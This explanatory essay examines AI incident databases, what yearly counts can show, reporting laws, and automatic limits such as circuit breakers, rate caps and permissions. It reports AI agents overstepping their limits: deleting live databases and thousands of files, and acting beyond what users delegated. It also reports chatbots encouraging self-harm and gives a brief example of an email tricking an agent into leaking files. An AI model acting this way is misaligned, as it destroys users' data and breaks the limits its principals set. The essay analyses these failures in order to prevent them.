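The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. One entry from 1 December 2026 records only a forecast, a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could destroy up to $500 trillion in asset values. When Mengesha and colleagues checked the monitor earlier that year, hazards made up more than a third of its entries.

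The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to label them by cause and type of risk, so a trend in the tracker isn't independent confirmation of the same trend in AIID. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* calls its patterns "indicative" and warns of sampling bias.

| Collection | Who selects | What qualifies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | Alleged harm or near-harm involving AI | 1,505 incidents (June 2026) |
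| AIAAIC | Human editors | Incidents and controversies, including some automation without AI | 2,249 (June 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Language models | Incidents and hazards in the news | About 19,533 (December 2026) |
| MIT tracker | AIID's editors | Same as AIID | Follows AIID |

The June figures come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which used both collections. By the end of July, AIID's numbering had reached Incident 1618.

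### What a yearly count measures

AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports. Neither series can show by itself whether AI systems are failing more often, because a count is the product of three things:

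recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of them recorded

AIID's count rose by 55%. Many combinations of changes would produce that rise:

| Amount of use | Share recorded | Harmful events per use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Up 55% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Halved | Up 55% |

The amount of use, or *exposure*, is especially hard to find for AI agents. Developers know how many tasks their agents carry out, but the databases don't have those figures.

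The share of incidents that gets recorded is also unknown. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and pass it on, and then it has to be picked up for the database and judged relevant. If 70% of events get through each filter, only 12% get through all six. If the rate at each filter rises to 80%, 26% get through all six, and the count more than doubles even though the number of events hasn't changed.

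Some kinds of failure are much less likely than others to be recorded. A chatbot's shocking answer to an English speaker can be in the news within hours, while a credit program that quietly marks down residents of certain postcodes may never have an identifiable victim. These databases therefore probably greatly underrepresent silent failures such as MiDAS's wrong fraud findings.

The editors' own interests also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 are about Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because the editor noticed reports about its election and looked for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The batch also includes late additions, some from years earlier and one, Summer Yue's trouble with her email agent, from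 February. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that AIID's totals for past years keep changing.

Automatic collection can count the same event more than once. The OECD's software compares articles only within a four-day window, so it can record a later article about an old event as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of cases still rose, but far less than the number of entries.

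### The Agent Incident Registry

A database for agents can record details that general ones leave out, such as whether the agent acted on its own and whether anyone attacked it. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry for this purpose and closed its first version in September 2026. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, then merged duplicates, which left 487. Each record needs a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation.

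The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. If a researcher shows that an email can trick an agent into leaking files, but no customer's files are leaked, the registry classifies the incident as a demonstration.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw somebody found and disclosed | 199 | 2 |
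| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm appears in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. That share depends mostly on how many records come from each route. If security researchers disclosed 200 more flaws that had not yet caused harm, the share would fall to 27%, even though no agent had become safer.

The 92 failures with no attacker include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked for. Harm followed in 95% of them, but this doesn't mean that 95% of agents' mistakes are harmful, because developers have little reason to publish near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a database.

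Kumar and colleagues then narrow the registry to 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, itself took the action. In 81 of these, or 24%, somebody suffered real harm. One security-research website was the main source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without them, the share of records involving real harm is 31%.

The most tempting figures in the registry concern autonomy. Real harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, which respond to a user's requests, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. A reader could easily conclude that full autonomy makes an agent almost seven times as dangerous. Grouping the same records by how they became public gives a very different picture:

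| Records with real harm | Assistants | Fully autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and failures in real use | 6 of 7 | 30 of 33 |
| Disclosed flaws and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 2 of 26 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

For both assistants and fully autonomous agents, nearly all records of events in real use involve harm, while hardly any records of disclosed flaws or demonstrations do. The overall share of records involving harm is much lower for assistants mainly because 92% of their records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 44% for fully autonomous agents. If assistants had the same mix of records as autonomous agents, their share would be about 49% instead of 8%.

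That correction is based on only seven assistant records from real use, so it is very rough. It also doesn't show that autonomy is safe. Autonomous agents may have more records from real use because they fail there more often, and we can't tell from the registry without also knowing how many agents of each kind were running.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and a frightening registry would help sales. One member of the team made or settled all the initial labels, and a second person checked every record but could see the existing labels. However, the team says repeatedly that its counts are not estimates of risk, and it publishes the breakdown that undermines its most alarming comparison.

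AIID also has a possible conflict of interest. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) invites sponsorship from companies that sell risk and compliance services, and offers them "direct input into the development of the database". These companies benefit when AI seems risky. This is a reason to want several collections with different funders, though it is not evidence that the current records are biased.

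### A taxonomy of 695 failures

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026) sorts 695 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC by what went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. Its definition of an agent is broad. In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved at each step, and many of these concern chatbots, including one that declared its love for a journalist. The 695 incidents are therefore not all cases of agents running commands on their own.

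The taxonomy has 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can belong to several. In the most common kind, with 261 incidents, an agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In 224 incidents, people couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, and in 152 an error went unnoticed until it had affected other people or later steps. All 12 kinds occur at both low and high autonomy, so a designer who has the user take part in every step changes the form of a failure but doesn't rule out any of the 12. The researchers acknowledge that the frequencies describe only the published record.

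The researchers checked a random tenth of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 of those 280 records were incidents that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed nearly 230 relevant incidents, about a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of categories is more reliable than the counts.

The researchers also compared the two databases. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and AIID had 16, but only six were in both. Ecologists use this sort of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. If the two databases were independent samples, the number of such incidents would be about

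20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53

and since the two together contain 30, they would be missing about 23.

The databases aren't independent, because both depend on the news. An event that journalists never heard about has almost no chance of entering either one, which lowers the estimate. Differences in titles raise it, since the same event may have "agent" in its title in only one database. The estimate is too unreliable to use as a total, but it shows that neither database is close to complete, even for events that became public.

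### Is the destruction growing?

A common argument says that destruction by AI is already happening, and growing. The second half usually rests on totals like those that Booth (2026) gave in TIME, where AIID's reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and passed the 2024 total within the first ten months of 2025. The full argument needs more than that:

1. AI systems have destroyed valuable things in real use, with no attacker involved.
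2. The number of recorded incidents is rising.
3. Destruction of this kind accounts for part of the rise.
4. The events themselves have become more common, and people aren't merely recording more of them.
5. Each use of an AI system has become more likely to end in destruction.

Both premises are true. On the first, the users in the Replit and PocketOS cases got their data back, but other deletions were permanent.

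The third is uncertain because the totals mix very different events. Of the 148 incidents in AIID's summer batch, 64 were scams, political manipulation or sexual imagery, mostly involving fake pictures, video or voices. Only 11 were in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those were attacks. The yearly total could rise steeply because of deepfakes while the number of deleted databases stayed the same.

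I think the fourth premise is probably true, because far more people now give agents access to their files and servers. But I am inferring this from wider use, and no database has measured it. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That is weak evidence against a rise, since the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits.

Nobody has established the fifth premise for AI agents. It is separate from the fourth because the total number of deletions can rise while the risk per task falls. An insurer that covers thousands of companies needs to know the total, while a company choosing an agent needs to know the risk per task.

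Mengesha and colleagues, for example, estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total number of these conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%.

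These estimates depend on a long chain of assumptions. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and published its own scores for how well its models respond. Mengesha and colleagues applied both the percentage and the scores to every company's chatbots. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, their model gave a 59% probability that use was rising while the risk per conversation was falling, 10% that both were rising, and 32% that the trend was unclear. Even the best available attempt to include exposure therefore gives only moderate support to its conclusion.

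In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed AI failures since the 1950s and suggested that they would steadily become more frequent and more serious. He was probably right about frequency, if that means the number of failures. But the number would rise even if AI became safer, provided that use grew faster than safety improved.

His forecast about seriousness is harder to check. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about their cause, extent and severity is unavoidable. A single AIID entry can also describe one death or tens of thousands of bad chatbot replies. Worse failures than those of 2016 are easy to name because a longer list of incidents usually includes a more severe extreme. To test the forecast properly, researchers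 would have to compare the full range of severity in two periods, using the same inclusion rules.

### Robotaxis and the value of counting miles

Robotaxis are the main exception to the lack of data on how much systems are used. Companies testing driverless cars in California must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The collisions covered in the news can therefore be compared with those companies must report.

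Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared AIID's monthly count of self-driving incidents with California's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.12, so one series accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Allowing for delays in news coverage barely raised the correlation. The two sources don't cover exactly the same cars, since AIID also includes Teslas under human supervision and cars outside California, but the comparison still shows how badly a count based on news can track collisions.

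Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID's incidents by California's driverless mileage. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents was flat, while incidents per mile seemed to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, since random variation alone would produce one at least as large about a quarter of the time. The study also used the same news-based incidents that had matched the official reports poorly. McGregor may still be right to use self-driving cars as an example of a technology that is becoming more common and safer per mile.

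Waymo's researchers have better evidence on a different question, whether its cars crash less than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed study of 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023, they counted 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. In a later study of 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, they found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury or death. The 85% figure is less certain, with a plausible range of 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare.

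These are Waymo's own studies, but outsiders can check much of the data because federal rules require companies to report crashes. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have produced. Insurance claims reflect who was liable, so this study partly measures something different from the crash counts.

Critics object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without modern safety features. The objection is fair when judging whether robotaxis are as safe as a good driver. The average is closer to the right comparison for estimating how safety would change if robotaxis replaced the trips people actually take, though taxi passengers may otherwise have used a professional driver or a bus.

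Koopman has long argued that nobody yet has enough miles to compare deaths. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better than this, its operator would need about

3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

without a single death, and more if there were any. Waymo announced in February 2026 that it had passed 200 million. Over that distance, a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would cause 2.4 deaths on average and would have a 9% chance of causing none. Counting deaths is also harder than it sounds. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The crash involved a Waymo, but the Waymo did nothing to cause it.

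The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile is strong, but it covers only Waymo's cars on the roads the company has chosen. A crash rate also leaves out other kinds of failure, such as the stoppage in Wuhan.

### What companies must report

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about AI accidents. McGregor observes that a record of failures helps a company improve its product but can also be used against it in a liability case. Companies already cooperate on security flaws, McGregor notes, which may help explain why the Agent Incident Registry has more than twice as many disclosed flaws as accidents. Laws can require companies to report what they would not volunteer, but current laws cover few of the failures in this record.

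| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | 2 to 15 days | Originally August 2026 |

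The dates for the two American laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The deadlines for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, come from *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which describes even these deadlines as slow for an emergency. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 for most and August 2028 for those built into products. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

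Mengesha and colleagues describe both American laws as covering only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of companies. California's law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If an agent deletes a small company's database, the harm falls far below that threshold. The EU's rules cover more companies and more kinds of harm, but the reports go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them.

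Each year from 2027, California must publish an anonymized summary of the incident reports it receives. The summaries will help show what the most serious incidents have in common, but a handful of reports can't give a failure rate. The state already requires robotaxi companies to report how many miles their cars drive, but it doesn't require developers of AI agents to report how many tasks their agents perform.

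## Limits that act without waiting for a person

A report filed 72 hours after an incident may help other companies, but by then the damage has usually been done. Even staff who are watching as it happens can be too slow to prevent it. Operators can therefore build limits into the system beforehand, such as a *circuit breaker*, a rule that automatically halts or slows the system when a measured quantity passes a set threshold.

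The operator can cap the rate of harm, cap the total, or make actions reversible for long enough that people can undo them. To set a cap on the rate, the operator divides the largest loss it could tolerate by a realistic time to stop:

maximum rate = tolerable loss ÷ time to stop

Suppose a shop lets a program issue refunds and can afford to lose $6,000. At night, its staff would need two hours to notice a fault and switch the program off, so the shop should cap refunds at $50 a minute. If legitimate refunds never exceed $20 a minute, the cap won't delay any of them. If they reach $200 a minute after Christmas, the shop must either delay some of them or raise the cap and make sure staff can stop the program within 30 minutes.

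It's easy to underestimate how long staff will take to stop a fault. If the manager bases the cap on a daytime drill in which they took ten minutes, the cap will be $600 a minute, and a fault at 3 a.m. that takes two hours to stop could cost $72,000.

A cap on the total limits the loss however slowly people respond. If the program pauses after paying out $6,000 in a day, the shop loses at most $6,000 that day even if everyone is asleep, though a busy day will also trigger the pause. Neither cap helps when a single action can do all the damage, so the operator needs a way to undo such actions.

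### Checking orders before they reach the market

American stockbrokers have had to use such caps since July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the requirement, gives an example of trading without them. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

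Suppose the broker could bear $12 million of unwanted orders. Spread over two minutes, that allows only about 17 orders a second, which is too few for a firm that normally sends 1,000. A cap on the total would suit the firm better, because it could trade at full speed and the cap would stop a runaway program after two seconds.

Under the market access rule, brokers must check orders before sending them to an exchange. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like mistakes, such as those priced far from the current market. With limited exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade directly under the broker's name and relied on the customers' assurances that they had suitable controls.

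The rule had applied for more than a year when Knight Capital's router malfunctioned. According to the SEC, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check could have stopped the failure almost immediately, since only 212 customer orders went in and millions came out. Knight had reviewed its controls, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. It paid too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

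These checks also cover only one broker at a time. In the Flash Crash, every firm could have stayed within its own limits while prices collapsed, so exchanges need limits on prices too.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

American exchanges use a system called limit up-limit down (LULD) for single shares. Computers work out the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes and set a band around it. If the average is $25 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, buyers have 15 seconds to take it. If the offer is still there after that, trading pauses for five minutes.

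The whole market halts if the S&P 500 index falls far enough below its previous close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors, gives the current thresholds:

| What the limit covers | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies and selected funds, above $3 | 5% from the five-minute average | Five-minute pause |
| Other shares above $3 | 10% | Five-minute pause |
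| Shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | Five-minute pause |
| Shares below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | Five-minute pause |
| Whole market, Level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% | 15-minute halt |
| Whole market, Level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute halt |
| Whole market, Level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Market closes for the day |

The price bands on many individual shares double in width in the last 25 minutes of the day, and Levels 1 and 2 of the market-wide circuit breaker don't halt trading after 3:25 p.m. Until 2013, the lowest market-wide threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell about 9% in the 2010 Flash Crash, which wasn't enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

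The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions when a share reached the edge of its price band. In 89% of them, somebody traded or cancelled the order within 15 seconds, which avoided a pause. The other 11% led to 10,763 pauses, about 43 per trading day and 22.5% more than in 2024. Most were in smaller companies' shares. The committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, saw no need to adjust the bands. Nobody knows how many crashes the pauses prevented, because nobody knows where prices would have gone without them.

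Price bands would have blocked the Flash Crash trades at one cent and $100,000. They would not stop a slower slide, because the average price they are measured from falls too. A share that falls steadily by 1% a minute never reaches a 5% band, yet it loses 45% of its value in an hour.

The bands have so far applied only during the regular trading day. On 5 August 2026 the SEC approved temporary bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges expected to begin on 6 December, according to an LULD Plan filing. Fewer orders are usually waiting at night, so one large order can move a price further.

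### 24 August 2015

The most severe test of the price bands came on Monday 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower amid worries about the Chinese economy. The bands paused trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* gives an estimate of about 85%. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 to these funds, which can't be right because the SEC's staff recorded a pause in the shares of at least one very large company.

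Another safeguard contributed to the pauses. On volatile days, the New York Stock Exchange opened its shares partly by hand. By 9:35 a.m., five minutes after trading began, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but this is much riskier when many of those shares aren't trading on their main exchange. Waiting orders for funds were more than 90% below their usual level in the opening minutes, so the heavy selling met very few buyers.

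The late openings don't fully explain the price swings and trading pauses. The price of a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 index also swung wildly, although Nasdaq opens trading in its listed shares electronically at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses came from both a surge in trading and a shortage of waiting orders.

The market-wide halt did not trigger, probably because it relied on out-of-date prices. The official S&P 500 index generally uses the last price from each share's main exchange, which was Friday's closing price for shares that had not yet opened in New York. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the largest fund that follows it was down 7.8% and the shares in that fund were down about 8% at current prices. These figures come from the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*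 (2015), and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary.

A halt might not have left investors better off. By 9:40 the same fund had risen above its opening price, so a 15-minute halt could have delayed the recovery.

### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% just after 1:10 p.m. After trading resumed, the index took about six minutes to reach a 7% fall. On 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and its loss reached 7% a minute or two after the halt ended. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

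Traders may have sold early because they feared the market would close before they could. This is known as the *magnet effect*. Suppose a fund manager expects prices to recover by 1% this afternoon if the market stays open, but to be 5% lower tomorrow if it closes first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a closure is below one in six. As the index nears the threshold, the chance rises above that level and the manager sells. The sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives other managers a reason to sell. In a mathematical model by the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, a circuit breaker likewise made prices more likely to reach the threshold.

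The Chinese evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Investors were already worried about the economy and the currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Shares rose about 2% on the first day without the circuit breaker, but state-backed funds were reportedly buying.

American experience suggests that the rush isn't inevitable. The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, according to TD Ameritrade. *Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reports that trading on 9 March lasted less than five minutes before the halt. The index did not go on to reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days, though it closed down about 12% on 16 March. Money's *Could Automatic Trading Halts Stop a Stock Market Crash?* reports that the index came within 1.44 percentage points of a halt in April 2025, but it did not trigger one.

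One likely reason is the distance between thresholds. In China, a market that reopened after the first halt was only two percentage points from closing for the day. In the United States, a market that reopens after the first halt is six points from another 15-minute halt and 13 from closing for the day. A trader who expects to wait 15 minutes has much less reason to rush to sell than one who might be unable to trade until the next day.

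### Limits in software

Software companies often release a change to a few machines first and continue only if those machines stay healthy. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rules to 1% of its customers' computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The precaution is much weaker against rare faults. If a defect crashes one machine in 100,000 each day, a one-day trial on 1,000 machines has only a 1% chance of revealing it. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 300,000 machine-days of testing. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 was even harder to prevent this way, because the conditions that exposed the defect arose months after the release.

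With *automatic rollback*, software monitors a measure such as the error rate and restores the previous version if the measure gets worse. This could have shortened the period when Claude put Thai words into English answers, if Anthropic had been counting characters from the wrong alphabet. It would not have helped at Knight, where removing the new code activated the old fault on seven more servers. Rollback also doesn't recover data that the new code has deleted.

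Software that automatically rolls back faulty releases can also undo healthy ones. Suppose it checks a healthy release once a minute and wrongly detects a problem one time in 1,000. It will undo the release more than once a day on average. If it waits for three bad readings in a row, and the readings are independent, the chance of a false alarm from any three checks falls to one in a billion. But a real failure then does damage for at least two minutes longer. The chance of a false alarm is also probably higher than one in a billion, because whatever disturbs one reading often disturbs the next.

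A *rate limit* caps how many actions a program can take in a given time. The agent that deleted 48,218 of a developer's files took less than two minutes. With a limit of 100 deletions a minute, it would have deleted fewer than 200 files in that time and needed eight hours for the rest, so the developer could have saved most of them. A rate limit would not have protected PocketOS, because a single request deleted its database.

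A delay before the deletion took effect would have prevented the loss at PocketOS, but such a delay has to be longer than the time people need to notice. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before the staff return. A longer delay uses more storage and keeps personal data that someone may have asked the company to erase. Delaying the deletion of whole databases also doesn't protect a customer whose agent empties the tables inside one.

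Backups protect against both kinds of deletion if the agent's credentials don't give it access to them. With a nightly copy at a second provider, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, but the copy it first restored was three months old. Backups help less with silent failures. Every backup of the Replit database would have included the invented people along with the real records.

The remaining precaution is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. PocketOS would have kept its database if the token for web domains had been able to change only those domains. But some tasks need dangerous permissions. An agent that reorganises a folder of photographs has to move and rename files, and on an ordinary computer permission to do that usually includes permission to delete them.

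### What Railway, Replit and Amazon changed

Railway had a warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April 2026, a customer trying to repair a database deleted the wrong volume through the same route. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked on Railway's support forum whether anyone could recover it. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent, because the website's 48-hour undo period did not cover this route. Railway later recovered PocketOS's data, so it is unclear whether it could have recovered this customer's too. The customer describes making the mistake personally, which shows that people as well as agents bypass the website's protections.

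Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced the undo period that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab says Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. Together, these changes would have let PocketOS restore its own database within minutes.

There were still gaps in August. Railway's *Changelog #0303* (2026) reports that customers previously could not use the website to cancel the pending deletion of a bucket, another kind of storage. Those customers had needed Railway's help to make use of the delay. The same update let large customers limit which projects each employee can access.

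Permissions for agents have improved less. Railway's *Public API* describes tokens that work in only one environment. In the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau wanted a token that could read live data without changing it, but the accepted answer was that Railway had none. The answer recommended telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, a kind of safeguard that had already failed at PocketOS.

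Replit's change is stricter. Replit's *Development and production* states that its agent can't modify an app's live database and can view live data only through a read-only copy. If a customer removes a live database, Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days. Under these rules, Lemkin's agent could not have deleted his data, however it interpreted his code freeze.

The separation was in beta testing in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, but Replit did not shut down the shared databases from its older system until 8 June 2026. Under that system, copying an app could leave the original and the copy, including their published versions, connected to one database.

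An agent can still affect live data indirectly. When it changes the structure of the test database, for example by removing a column, Replit applies the same change to the live one at the next release. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets customers try them on a copy and waits for approval, but this safeguard depends on a person reading the warning. The restriction also covers only databases that Replit manages, so a customer who gives the agent the password to a database from another provider has to set the limits there.

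After Kiro's outage in December 2025, Amazon relied more on people. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro already asked for authorisation by default. Of the "numerous safeguards" Amazon says it added, it names only mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A colleague might well have questioned a request to delete and recreate an environment, but a role without permission to delete the environment would have blocked the action even if no one was paying attention.

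Amazon's retail business responded to its March outages in a similar way. NDTV reports that the company's 90-day reset covered 335 critical systems and required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The executive in charge called such measures "controlled friction", according to an internal note that Roytburg describes. A second review adds little if it misses the same problems as the first, as happened with CrowdStrike's checks.

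### What limits cost and how they fail

A limit can hurt the people who depend on the system it stops. An investor who needs cash can't sell during a trading halt, and a robotaxi's automatic stop can leave its passengers in fast traffic. The designer has to compare the harm from stopping, including when many copies stop at once, with the harm from continuing. Often the system can keep doing the harmless part of its work. A refund program that reaches its cap can still accept requests and hold them until morning, and a storage company can refuse deletions while still letting customers read their files.

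People switch off limits that interrupt them too often. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking in its test cars, and many users of coding agents turn on automatic approval. They may be right that most of the interruptions are unnecessary. If a limit triggers 50 times for each real failure, someone with a deadline has good reason to assume the next alert is another false alarm.

It helps to give control of the limit to someone who isn't in a hurry. The market access rule does this by making the broker, rather than its customer, responsible for the checks. A company can similarly require a second person to approve any exception and make the exception expire after an hour. These steps would slow down an engineer in a real emergency, so the company also needs someone on call who can approve an exception at any time.

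Limits can also fail like any other software. In August 2015, the market-wide halt relied on an index full of old prices. Microsoft had divided its service into separate units, but this did not contain the November 2026 outage. After its health checks removed working machines in 2025, AWS decided to limit those checks.

A broken limit is a silent failure if the system runs normally until it needs the limit. Operators can check for broken limits by deliberately exceeding each one in a safe setting, for example by sending an oversized order to a simulated exchange or deleting a worthless database and trying to restore it. Such a test would have shown Knight that its account's $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything.
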